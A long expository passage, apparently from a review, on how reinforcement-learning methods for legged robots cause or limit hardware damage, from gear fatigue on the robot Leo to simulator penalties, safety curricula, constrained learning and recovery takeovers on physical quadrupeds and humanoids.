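The team ran each rule 50 times. Fatigue is the final value of J, which can be read as the number of gears worn out during learning. Return is the total undiscounted reward.

| Rule | Fatigue | Minutes to gear failure, at start | Minutes to gear failure, after learning | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | 79.1 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
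| PADA | 1.9 | 339 | 699 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | 4.9 | 73 | 166 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU | 58.3 | 5.2 | 54.4 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| ε-PADA | 55.5 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| ε-OU | 63.2 | 4.4 | 15.8 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| OU-PADA | 2.9 | 378 | 1,292 | 12,435 | 2,811 |
| AC-OU | 49.7 | 4.4 | 21.1 | 2,348 | 1,951 |

PADA caused about one-fortieth as much fatigue as ε-greedy and raised the predicted time to the first gear failure from 4.4 to 339 minutes. Koryakovskiy and colleagues write in one sentence that PADA reduced this time, evidently by mistake. But the simulated robot also fell 44 per cent more often with PADA. They suggest that catching a fall may require a sudden reversal of the motor, which PADA prevents. PADA-2, which allows faster reversals, led to more fatigue and fewer falls than PADA, consistent with this explanation.

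Occasional random actions were not the main source of gear wear. The greedy rule takes none, yet its gears also lasted only 4.4 minutes at the start of learning. The three hybrids that soften only the exploring steps (ε-PADA, ε-OU and AC-OU) did no better. Gears lasted much longer early in learning only when the rule also restricted the non-exploring steps, probably because an untrained policy's preferred action changes erratically.

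Even with exploration switched off after training, the gait learned under ε-greedy would have broken a gear in about 12 minutes, because the policy kept reversing the voltage. The reward encouraged fast, energy-efficient walking but did not directly penalise these reversals.

OU noise produced the highest return and eight times as many falls as the greedy rule. With OU noise, the robot also learned to lift its legs high and take large steps. Just before landing, the swinging foot moved at an average of 0.87 m/s, compared with 0.66 m/s under ε-greedy. This comparison used only five runs, and the speeds varied widely. If the difference is real, the harder footsteps would add damage not counted in the fatigue score or the number of falls.

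In Meijdam's earlier simulations of Leo, PADA raised the predicted time to failure 108-fold, to about 39,000 seconds, without a clear change in the rate of falls, so they did not show the same trade-off. Meijdam removed the restriction after about two hours, when most of the simulated robots could already walk. That may have avoided some of the extra falls, but with only 15 runs the fall rates were too uncertain to tell.

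### Choosing between the rules

ε-PADA is the only hybrid with a better average than ε-greedy for fatigue, falls and return. It reduced falls by 30 per cent. Its advantages in fatigue and return are small compared with the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives the credit to a method with time-correlated noise, and its conclusion recommends ε-OU, which cut falls by 41 per cent but had a slightly lower average return than ε-greedy.

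PADA-2 may be more useful for protecting a robot. It caused a sixteenth of the fatigue that ε-greedy did and 16 per cent fewer falls. Its return was about 8 per cent lower, but that difference could be due to chance. No rule had both the lowest fatigue and the fewest falls.

The best choice depends on how much a gear costs relative to a fall. Compared with ε-greedy, PADA saves about 77 gears but adds 1,570 falls, so it reduces the total cost only if a gear costs more than 20 average falls. Compared with PADA-2, it saves only three gears and adds more than 2,100 falls, so it is worthwhile only if a gear costs as much as about 700 falls.

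Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA, PADA-2 or OU-PADA for Leo because its aluminium gears wear easily. For a robot that has tougher steel gears and can withstand crashes, they suggest OU or OU-PADA for the higher return. Their advice for Leo is hard to reconcile with Schuitema's judgement that the robot could not survive 5,000 falls, because only PADA-2 of the three recommended rules stayed below that number. In one passage they also rank OU-PADA just behind the greedy rule for avoiding falls, but their results table lists more than six times as many falls for OU-PADA.

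### How far the results apply

The simulated gear lifetime of 4.4 minutes is close to the real robot's five minutes, but this is weak evidence that torque reversals broke Leo's gears. The fatigue model leaves out falls and footsteps, and Meijdam's version underestimated the life of real gearboxes by a factor of about forty. The ranking of the rules is more believable than the predicted lifetimes, because limiting voltage changes also protected the gears in the physical tests. The number of falls is also a crude measure, because it counts a gentle collapse the same as a hard crash.

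The comparison also favoured some rules over others. The researchers took the settings for ε-greedy and PADA from earlier work but tuned the other rules for the highest return. Different settings might have caused less damage.

All these results come from one small robot and an algorithm that switched between seven fixed voltages. Many later policies, including the one for ANYmal, output target joint angles instead, so the gears in those robots may wear differently.

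Koryakovskiy and colleagues concluded that reducing both kinds of damage would require faster learning, since a robot that needs fewer trials has fewer chances to break. In *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (2018), Koryakovskiy used the physical Leo again, with a controller based on an approximate model of the robot and reinforcement learning to compensate for the model's errors.

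## Training moves into simulation, 2018 to 2026

The thousands of falls that Leo needed to learn to walk would damage no hardware in a physics simulator. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sim-to-Real* that simulation is a faster, cheaper and safer place to learn locomotion. They trained Minitaur, a quadruped with eight motors, to trot and gallop in simulation, and both gaits worked on the physical robot without further training.

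Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, so it has no gearboxes that could break. Hwangbo and colleagues then showed that training in simulation also worked for ANYmal, whose joints have high-ratio gears. Their policies kept running for more than three months on a heavily used robot, even after it received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original.

A policy trained in simulation still has to run on a real robot, where any hard landings it learned put load on the gears. Hwangbo and colleagues' fastest policy drove ANYmal's motors to their limits of 40 Nm and 12 radians per second.

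### Modelling the motors

According to the survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), engineers can make a simulator-trained policy work on hardware either by making the simulator more accurate or by training the policy to tolerate the simulator's errors.

Tan and colleagues put much of their effort into the motors. The simulator's built-in motor control could remain stable at settings that would make a real motor oscillate. They replaced it with the standard equation for a direct-current motor:

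τ = K(V − Kω)/R

Here τ is the torque, V the supplied voltage, ω the motor's speed, R its electrical resistance and K a constant of the motor. A spinning motor generates a voltage Kω that opposes the supply, so the available torque falls as the motor speeds up. Policies that worked in simulation often left the real Minitaur sinking or unable to lift its feet, because this equation still overestimated the torque. A real motor's torque levels off at high current, and the team added a curve to account for that.

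They also measured delays by sending a motor a brief voltage spike and timing the response. It took about 3 milliseconds through the motor's own controller and usually 15 to 19 through the computer that ran the policy. During training, the simulator delayed the policy's readings to match. A policy trained with instant readings can oscillate on the real robot, and in a geared joint each oscillation drives the teeth across their backlash.

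ANYmal's motors were too complicated to model with an equation like this, so Hwangbo and colleagues used a neural network to predict their torque. During walking, its predictions were off by about 1 Nm on average, compared with 5.7 Nm for a model that assumed an ideal motor.

### Varying the physics

Domain randomization draws new values at the start of each episode for quantities that are hard to measure or that change as a robot wears. Tan and colleagues varied Minitaur's mass by up to 20 per cent and its inertia by up to 50 per cent. The range for inertia was wider because they had weighed the parts but only estimated their inertia.

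Randomization can greatly reduce falls. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained miniature humanoids to play one-against-one soccer (*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). When they left out randomization and random pushes, the physical robots fell every one or two steps.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a simulated two-legged robot with a 15 kg load collapsed backwards if its policy had trained on a narrow range of conditions. Training on a wide range had the drawback that the robot tended to move conservatively.

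Randomization also covers only what the simulator contains. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to 20 per cent in the inertia of ANYmal's body parts, because the computer model left out cables and electronics. Varying the masses can account for a cable's weight, but it can't teach a policy to avoid straining the cable or catching a limb on it. The soccer robots' hook-shaped forearms sometimes snagged on the robots' cabling, and Haarnoja and colleagues solved the problem by fitting forearms of a different shape.

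### Putting a price on hardware loads

A policy that transfers perfectly can still land hard, so designers add penalties. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, give a full list of weights for the Unitree Go1, a quadruped they trained in Nvidia's Isaac simulator. Eight of their fourteen penalties bear most directly on hardware. At each step these add up to

P = 0.0005|τ| + 0.0002|α| + 1.5|Δa| + 0.00002ΣF² + 100L + 10S + 10H + C

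The first three terms cover the joint torques τ, the joint accelerations α and the change Δa in the policy's output since the previous step. F is the force on each foot in newtons. L and S are the numbers of joints beyond their angle and speed limits, and H and C are the numbers of thighs and calves touching something.

The table applies these weights to example values. For comparison, the robot earns 5 points per step for exactly matching the commanded walking speed.

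| Quantity | Example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque, all joints | 40 Nm | 0.02 |
| Joint acceleration, all joints | 200 rad/s² | 0.04 |
| Change in the policy's output | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Force on one foot | 400 N | 3.2 |
| One calf touching something | Any force | 1 |
| One joint past its angle limit | Any amount | 100 |

The penalty on changes in output discourages jerky commands, which can reverse the torque and wear the gears. The joint-limit penalty is so large because earlier policies had reached a joint limit for a single time step. The foot-force penalty grows with the square of the force, so an 800 N landing adds 12.8 points, four times as much as a 400 N landing. A calf strike adds the same penalty as a foot force of about 224 N.

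This simulator computes the physics every 2 milliseconds, but the policy acts only every 20 milliseconds. If a program calculates the force penalty from a single reading of the foot force per policy step, it could completely miss a 6-millisecond landing spike like the MIT Cheetah's. It needs to record the peak or average force between steps.

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz included the foot-force penalty to soften contact and lower the risk of hardware damage. Their tests on the physical Go1 covered speed tracking and recovery from three kicks, which made the robot stumble but not fall. They did not test whether the penalty reduced wear.

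Hwangbo and colleagues found it unintuitive to express some hazards as penalties in training, including high impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. Getting ANYmal to stand up after a fall was as simple as their other tasks, but they had to revise the penalties several times to make it do so safely.

### Knee gears on the soccer robots

Haarnoja and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the Robotis OP3, a humanoid that is 51 cm tall and weighs 3.5 kg. The final policy walked nearly three times as fast as the scripted gait available for the robot. Earlier versions of the policy broke knee gears, which the team traced to the feet hitting the ground or the ball during dynamic gaits and kicks.

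The team responded by penalizing peaks above 5 Nm in the simulated knee load, with a weight of 0.01. The simulated motors could produce at most 4.1 Nm, so the policy could use their full torque without penalty, and any load above 5 Nm had to come at least partly from an impact. The team also added a reward for keeping the trunk upright, because the policies had learned to lean forward, which made the gait faster but often toppled the real robot.

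With both terms in place, the policies "rarely broke knee gears". Haarnoja and colleagues give no counts. They also protected the robots by fitting bumpers to the torso, altering the hip joints to prevent fatigue breakages and laying rubber tiles on the pitch. None of these changes was aimed at the knees, so the penalty probably explains most of the improvement there, though the softer floor may have helped.

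The load penalty covered only the knees, and other parts continued to wear. Hip joints worked loose and joint sensors lost their calibration, so the robots' performance degraded quickly and they needed regular maintenance.

### A gear that broke on the second flip

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a hopping robot to do a front flip, which has a much harder landing. The robot is a single leg that weighs 12.45 kg and stands 0.89 m tall when straight. One motor drives the knee, and two more move the ankle through a shared linkage.

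Many training set-ups give each motor a fixed torque limit, although the torque a motor can produce falls as it speeds up. Kang and colleagues trained one policy with fixed limits, and it completed a flip in the simulator it was trained in. Under realistic limits, it turned too slowly and landed before finishing the rotation. The team therefore used realistic limits throughout training for the policy they ran on the robot.

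Motor limits did not protect the gears. One policy was trained with a penalty on contact impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. The physical robot completed one flip, but when it landed the second, it fractured the sun gear, the central gear of an ankle gearbox. A smaller impulse at the foot doesn't guarantee a smaller load on each motor, because the linkage can redistribute the force.

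The team therefore calculated the load that contact puts on each joint:

τ = ΣJᵀλ/Δt

λ is the impulse at a contact point, and Δt is the length of a simulation step. The matrix J describes how the contact point moves when each joint turns, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the foot into torques at the joints. The program averaged the size of this load over the simulation steps in each control step, so a spike between two policy commands still counted.

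The penalty rises slowly with the load at first, then steeply near a limit of 30 Nm. Before weighting, it grows by about 0.6 points as the load increases from 0 to 20 Nm, by about 6 from 20 to 31 Nm, and by about 67 from 31 to 40 Nm. Impacts are so short, however, that a policy might still earn more reward overall with an occasional overload. When the load passed a critical threshold, the program therefore ended the episode half of the time, as a broken gear would end a real trial. It let the other half continue so that an untrained policy could still explore.

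The resulting policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak load on the sun gear fell from about 21 to 17 Nm, and the robot completed eight trials without a mechanical failure. Eight trials on one machine is a small sample, and Kang and colleagues could only infer the loads from the joint's acceleration, but the later and lower peak fits the change in landing.

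### Heat, flex and contact

The knee and ankle penalties relied on loads that the simulators could already compute, but most simulators don't model some other causes of damage. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists common simplifications: simulated links don't bend, joints often have no backlash, and batteries rarely lose voltage under load. Simulators also tend to omit wear and heat.

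*Olaf* (2025) describes a robot built to look like an animated character. Its neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds under a policy trained without a heat penalty, and the team stopped the test to save the motor.

Penalising motor heat during training requires a model of how motors warm up. The simulators used for reinforcement learning lack one, so *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* adds it. Because motors heat up slowly, Ségas and colleagues penalised the temperature the hottest motors would eventually reach if the robot kept moving in the same way. This predicted temperature changes within a single stride, so the learning algorithm can connect it to the gait. The thermal model's typical error was below 1 °C, even on robots whose data had not been used to build it.

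Protecting motors from heat can also reduce a robot's mobility. The policy in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept the robot in a cautious posture even when its motors were cool, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* addresses this with a second policy that adjusts the commands of an ordinary locomotion policy. The second policy's reward encourages it to intervene only when a motor is at risk of overheating.

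Flexible bodies cause impacts that a rigid simulation does not predict. The 3D-printed robots in *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026) sagged as they walked, and their swinging legs touched the ground too early. The researchers suspected body flex, backlash and friction, but did not measure how much each contributed.

Impact forces are also hard to simulate. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three widely used simulators with recorded impacts. The simulators reproduced a tossed cube's landing surprisingly well when it did not bounce, but generally failed to reproduce bounces. They captured the overall motion of the biped Cassie landing from a jump, but differences between the real robot and its model limited their accuracy. Errors in modelling the leg can also carry over to ground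 forces, according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026).

Penalizing simulated force can still help when the forces are inaccurate, as long as the simulator gives hard landings higher forces than soft ones. A fixed threshold, such as the soccer robots' 5 Nm, depends more on the accuracy of the simulated values.

### Collisions hidden by task success

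A policy can also damage a robot in ways that the simulator records but the success rate doesn't reflect. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues studied this at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026). A typical training curriculum moves the robot to harder terrain as its performance improves. The robot can have the same success rate on two kinds of terrain even if it often bangs its shanks on one of them, so the curriculum gives it no extra practice there.

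The Predictive Safety Curricula method directs training towards conditions where it predicts trouble. In the version for the ANYmal-D model, the program computes a safety cost at every step, which rises when the trunk tilts beyond 60 degrees, part of a leg folds to within 35 cm of the centre of the body, or a thigh or shank touches something with more than 1 N of force.

A second neural network, called a critic, learns to predict the total future cost from the robot's current state, giving less weight to later costs. It outputs 32 values that span the range of likely totals. The program averages the highest two, which represent roughly the worst 6 per cent of outcomes, then averages the result over the whole episode to get a risk score for each combination of terrain, difficulty and commanded speed.

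The program then chooses 30 per cent of the next training conditions at random and the rest by priority, with a weight of 0.7 on predicted risk, 0.2 on the time since the robot last practised at that difficulty, and 0.1 on how little it has practised there. It also replays random disturbances from risky episodes. The reward is unchanged and already penalised the falls and collisions that make up the safety cost. The baseline policy was therefore also trained to avoid hitting the robot's shanks, but with less practice in the situations where that was likely.

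The team tested the policies on two physical robots. One was a production stair-climbing robot, using policies from the training system for the explosion-safe ANYmal-X. It climbed and descended one staircase 50 times with each policy. The other, an ANYmal-D, crossed a step 25 cm high 100 times for each of three training runs per method. The ANYmal-D test also included a learning-progress curriculum, which favours conditions where the robot's reward is changing.

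| Test and training method | Trials with a shank strike | Foot scuffs |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, baseline | 33 of 50 | 14 |
| Stairs, Predictive Safety Curricula | 0 of 50 | 7 |
| Step, baseline | 25.7 per 100 | 31.0 per 100 |
| Step, learning progress | 29.0 per 100 | 14.3 per 100 |
| Step, Predictive Safety Curricula | 10.7 per 100 | 29.0 per 100 |

On the stairs, the baseline policy completed 49 of 50 trials and the new one all 50, at almost identical average speeds. By completion and speed alone, the two policies were about equally good. These measures can miss shank strikes, which rarely stop a robot from reaching the top, and the simulated stair test did not count them as failures either.

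The difference on the stairs is too large to be chance variation between trials, but the test covered one policy of each kind on one staircase. The reduction was smaller, at 58 per cent relative to the baseline, in the ANYmal-D test, which allows for differences between training runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues counted contacts from recordings and did not measure damage.

Leaving the feet out of the safety cost affected the result. On the step, the robot scuffed its feet twice as often under the new policy as under the learning-progress policy. The researchers suggest that training moved some contact from the shanks to the feet instead of reducing it overall.

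### Would a better simulator be enough?

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, make a strong case for fitting the simulator closely to the robot. They hang a robot in the air, swing all its joints at increasing frequency for 20 to 60 seconds, and search for the simulator settings that best reproduce the recorded motion. A twelve-joint robot needs 49 settings: four for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and angle offset) and one shared delay. Policies trained this way, without randomizing the robots' own dynamics, worked on three main robots and ten others.

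This is good evidence that a careful model can replace much of the randomization, but weaker evidence about damage. The team avoided all contact during the measurements, so the fitted settings provide little information about impacts. Structural limits also kept the test swings on ANYmal to 2 per second, far slower than the spike when a foot lands. Bjelonic and colleagues still used two of their four reward terms to penalise collisions and fast foot touchdowns.

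Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy as

G = |J_sim − J_real|

where J is the expected total reward in simulation or on the real robot. If the reward ignores gear load, a policy can earn the same in both places and still break a real gear. A perfect simulator would reduce G to zero, but a falling gait that earned the most reward would still earn the most.

Much of the damage in these studies had little to do with physics missing from the simulators. The simulators could already compute the loads on the soccer robots' knees and the hopper's ankle, but the designers had to add penalties for those loads. ANYmal's simulator already detected shank contacts, and the policy needed more practice at avoiding them. A better simulator helps most directly with overheating, because without a heat model designers can only penalise rough substitutes such as torque.

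A standard rule in training ends an episode as soon as the robot's trunk touches an obstacle, which can keep the policy from learning how to handle a collision. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) warns that this rule can create a safety risk on the real robot.

Improving a simulator usually requires data from the real robot, and the most useful data can be the most dangerous to collect. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator for the humanoid Digit, after the real robot fell when it tried to walk backwards. The robot's recordings contained no valid backward walking, so the adjusted simulator could not reproduce the fall, and policies trained further in it failed in the same way as the original policy.

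Collecting data on real robots can also damage them. *ASAP* (2025) recorded agile movements on physical Unitree G1 humanoids to correct its simulator. The movements overheated motors and damaged two of the robots, and the paper suggested developing policies that take damage into account.

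## Learning on the physical robot under safety limits, 2018 to 2026

Some researchers accept the risk of damage and train on the robot itself, because no simulator exactly reproduces its motors, its wear and its contact with the ground. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a robot on a memory-foam mattress and on a doormat full of crevices, which are both very hard to model. Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gait in Eight* that training on the machine fits a policy to the one robot that will use it, whereas domain randomization prepares it for many approximate versions of that robot. A policy trained on the machine can also keep adapting as the battery drains and the joints wear.

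A robot that trains on the physical hardware has to learn in real time from its own falls, and Leo's gearboxes lasted only minutes under that kind of training. In 2018 Haarnoja and others taught a quadruped to walk from scratch in about two hours, but according to Ha and colleagues, a person had to intervene hundreds of times. Later projects have tried to reduce both the falls and the human work.

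### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

A designer who penalises impact has to choose the size of the penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses a limit on the safety cost, and the algorithm can work out the penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, define the problem as finding the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)]

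while keeping J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ)] ≤ h

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over many attempts. C is the safety cost, which in their work is 1 when the trunk is less than 10 cm above the ground and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the limit h.

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

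J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − h)

and raises λ whenever the cost is above the limit. When the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ again, but never below zero.

In the earlier worked example, a robot scored 4 by walking 3 m and 7 − 6w by using a falling gait that released 600 J, where w was the penalty per 100 J. Suppose the designer now allows an average of 100 J per attempt and replaces w with λ. At first λ is zero and the falling gait scores higher. That gait exceeds the limit, so λ increases, and once λ passes 0.5 walking scores higher. But walking uses none of the allowance, so λ decreases until the robot returns to the falling gait. The highest average score within the limit is 4.5, which the robot reaches by using the falling gait in one attempt out of six. A policy that scores higher by falling will therefore fall as often as the limit allows. If the limit is zero, only walking satisfies it.

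The algorithm also raises the penalty weight λ only after the robot has exceeded the limit, so on hardware it relies partly on falls to find the right weight. Yang and colleagues want the robot to stay within the limit throughout training, which is harder than making only the final policy safe.

### Training without an attendant

Ha and colleagues used a constraint on a 7 kg Minitaur, but they constrained its tilt instead of counting falls. Their safety measure was

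f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

and the algorithm had to keep its average at or above zero. The measure turns negative when the trunk leans too far in either direction. A near-fall therefore already raises λ, before anything has hit the floor.

Much of the system replaced the human attendant. A robot that learns only to walk forward soon leaves the training area, so the team trained separate policies for walking forward and backward. At the start of each episode, a scheduler chose the direction that pointed towards the middle of the area. This worked even with poor policies, because after 10 to 20 attempts the robot usually moved at least a centimetre the right way. If the robot still approached the edge, the program ended the episode but credited the policy with the reward expected from continuing, so that the algorithm would not treat reaching the edge like a fall.

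After a real fall, a hand-written controller stood the robot up. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt, so falls slowed training and could also damage the motors.

The robot learned to walk in both directions in about 1.5 hours on a flat area of 5 by 2 m. Two of three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on the mattress and 4.5 hours on the doormat, with 20 to 30 manual resets. The researchers attribute the extra resets largely to the smaller training areas.

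In simulation, with five runs per method, the constrained method fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with more than 100 times for the same algorithm without a safety term. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1 led to fewer falls than the constraint, while a weight of 100 reduced the walking reward. Finding the right fixed weight requires repeating the training many times, which is impractical on a physical robot. The constraint is useful because it avoids that search.

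Ha and colleagues also smoothed the motor commands to limit wear from jerky exploration, a problem researchers had studied in Leo's gearboxes. Their filter weakened changes faster than about five cycles per second, but the team did not measure how much wear it prevented.

### Taking over before a fall

The method of Yang and colleagues intervenes while the robot can still avoid a fall. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy takes control when the robot enters a set of risky states called the safety trigger set. For the Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg quadruped, any of these conditions triggers a takeover:

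- The trunk is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
- It pitches or rolls by more than about 15 degrees.
- It moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- It rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second.

The team tuned these limits on the physical robot by running a random policy and checking that the takeovers prevented falls. The learner loses one point for each step the recovery policy is in control, so training favours behaviour that needs fewer takeovers.

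Before returning control to the learner, the program uses a simplified physics model to predict where the learner's next actions would take the robot. It returns control only if every predicted state is outside the trigger set, because the learner might otherwise steer the robot straight back in. The standard prediction in simulation covered ten steps, or 0.16 seconds.

The researchers compared the method with other learning algorithms on four tasks, using a simulated 24 kg quadruped. With the method, the robot fell 48.6 per cent less often on average and earned similar or higher rewards. Longer predictions prevented more falls in the catwalk task, in which the robot places its left and right feet close together. The robot fell 551 times during training with no prediction, and 204 times when the program predicted 20 steps ahead. The longer prediction also increased recovery steps by 83 per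 cent and slightly lowered the reward. Making the trigger stricter by halving the limits on sideways speed and roll speed reduced falls from 335 to 275, but cut the reward by more than half.

A large relative reduction in falls can still leave many of them. The simulated robot fell in about 7 per cent of its 13,600 attempts while learning to balance on two legs, or nearly a thousand times.

The results on the physical A1 were much better. It did not fall in 45 minutes of training for an energy-efficient gait or in 29 minutes of catwalk training, and it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of two-leg balancing. These sessions add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. After training, the robot used 34 per cent less energy than with its standard trot and placed its feet 40.9 per cent closer together. In two-leg balancing it made up to four hops, twice as many as before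 training.

The physical robot used a simpler version of the method. Predictions took too much computing, so each takeover lasted a fixed one second. A controller tuned in simulation replaced the learned recovery policy because it worked better on the robot. The learner only adjusted quantities such as stepping frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller calculated the joint torques.

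That conventional controller probably prevented some falls, but it can't explain the whole result, because the comparison methods had the same controller and most of them could not complete ten attempts on the robot without falling. One older method with its own recovery policy avoided falls in the first round of catwalk training, but its learner got little practice. The recovery policy was in control for 75.6 per cent of the steps, compared with 6.8 per cent for the new method's recovery policy.

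### Letting the robot fall

Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, also used an A1 but let it fall and trained it to stand up again. They trained the recovery policy in simulation by dropping the simulated robot from about half a metre in random orientations. They rewarded the policy for rolling upright and, once the robot was upright, also for matching a standing pose.

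This recovery policy stood the real robot up every time, on every surface the team tried. Manufacturers' stand-up routines can take more than ten seconds, and the A1's built-in routine was less reliable on memory foam.

The robot started with walking policies trained in simulation, which worked badly. On a lawn, it made very little progress with one policy and tended to trip with another. Indoors, a side-stepping policy made it twitch violently and fall before finishing the movement. After less than two hours of training on the lawn, the robot could pace forward and backward with very few failures. It learned to side-step in less than 2.5 hours on each of three indoor surfaces.

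Those times include battery changes and robot malfunctions, but Smith and colleagues give no count of malfunctions or falls. Their results therefore don't show whether the A1 suffered more damage than it would have under a takeover rule. Standing up may also add some wear, since the robot recovers by rolling and jumping.

On a small quadruped, a takeover rule works well if a dependable controller already exists and the new task stays fairly close to what that controller can do. It works less well if the task looks like the start of a fall. In two-leg balancing, for example, the recovery controller was in charge for 82.5 per cent of the steps at first and still 67.5 per cent at the end. Letting the robot fall makes more sense when the starting policy fails at almost every attempt, provided the robot is light and sturdy and can get up by itself.

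### Eight minutes of practice

Bohlinger and colleagues trained a 12 kg quadruped called HoneyBadger from scratch on the hardware. It learned to walk forward in 20,000 control steps, a little over eight minutes of practice. The sessions lasted 17 to 40 minutes because people had to pick the robot up after falls and turn it around at the edge of the practice area.

The team compared two kinds of control. In one, the policy set target joint angles directly. In the other, a built-in rhythm made the robot trot on the spot, and the policy adjusted where the feet went. The table lists each session, including one with an older learning algorithm.

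| Control | Place and task | Top speed | Falls | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles, older algorithm | Office, forward | 0.013 m/s | 43 | 40 min |
| Joint angles | Office, forward | 0.85 m/s | 15 | 25 min |
| Rhythm | Office, forward | 0.3 m/s | 38 | 30 min |
| Joint angles | Cobblestones, forward | 0.25 m/s | 19 | 19 min |
| Rhythm | Cobblestones, forward | 0.33 m/s | 39 | 17 min |
| Joint angles | Cobblestones, all directions | Did not walk | 6 | 25 min |
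| Rhythm | Cobblestones, all directions | 0.25 m/s | 43 | 33 min |

In simulation, the robot never fell while learning with the built-in rhythm. On hardware, that method led to at least twice as many falls as joint-angle control in every comparison. The team blames a safety rule that stopped the robot when a joint came close to its limit. The rhythm often triggered this rule, which caused many unnecessary falls. The rule was meant to protect the joints, but it exposed the rest of the robot to more impacts, a problem that did not appear in simulation. Each row is a single session, so the exact numbers could easily change in a repeat.

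The robot fell least often in the session where it learned to stand still, so a low fall count is weak evidence for a training method unless the robot also learned the task.

Two sessions produced habits that resembled a falling gait, except that the impacts did not carry the robot forward. On the cobblestones, the joint-angle policy at first made the robot fall backward to avoid tipping forward, and only later learned to balance it with the front legs. In the office, the older algorithm settled on heavy front-leg jumps that barely moved the robot. The reward penalized tilt, turning and torque, but not impact. In simulation, these penalties halved the number of falls compared with rewarding speed alone.

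### Adjusting a small part of the policy

A robot that already has a working policy can practise with smaller changes to that policy, which are less likely to ruin its balance. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, froze a simulator-trained policy for the Unitree Go2 and added a small correction to each layer of its neural network. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers W, and the correction replaces W with W + BA, where B is a single column and A a single row. For a layer with 512 outputs and 256 inputs, the algorithm adjusts 768 numbers instead of 131,072. A recovery policy also took over when the robot tilted too far.

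Ordinary fine-tuning of a deliberately fragile trotting policy averaged 14.25 failures per run, counting falls, collisions and joint-limit violations. Adding the recovery policy alone reduced this to 7.5, and the small correction reduced it to zero. For jumping, the table gives averages of 69, 17.5 and 2, although the text gives 27 instead of 17.5. The researchers worked both in simulation and on a real Go2, and neither the table nor its discussion specifies which produced these counts, so they are weaker evidence about hardware than the falls on the physical A1.

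In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) used a similar approach to adapt a Go2 to wearing shoes. Their program keeps the robot inside a training area by always commanding it to walk towards a point within the area, much as the Minitaur's scheduler did. In simulation, 30,000 steps of adaptation reduced the fall rate in unusual footwear, such as skates and wooden sandals, from 55.4 to 6.3 per cent. When the physical robot wore flat shoes and was commanded to walk backward at 0.3 m/s, adaptation raised its speed from 0.10 to 0.25 m/s.

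### Why humanoids need more protection

A falling humanoid releases several times as much energy as a small quadruped, and the unpadded humanoid in the tests by Wang and colleagues needed repairs within one to three falls. At that rate, a session with 40 falls, like several of HoneyBadger's, would require more than a dozen repairs, and the ability to stand up again would be little help after a fall that broke the robot.

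Takeovers are also harder with a humanoid, because it has to keep balancing on one or two small feet, while a quadruped can settle onto four. A small random change to a motor command can start a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues also warn that a safety check trained in simulation inherits the simulator's errors. On a humanoid, such a check could easily react too late.

One solution is to hold the robot up. Teams often hang humanoids from a fixed frame, but the frame drags on the robot and limits its movement. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead used a robot arm connected to the humanoid's shoulders by four elastic ropes. The arm followed the humanoid as it moved, and a force sensor measured how hard the humanoid pulled. When the humanoid leaned too far or pulled too hard sideways, the arm lifted it back to its starting position.

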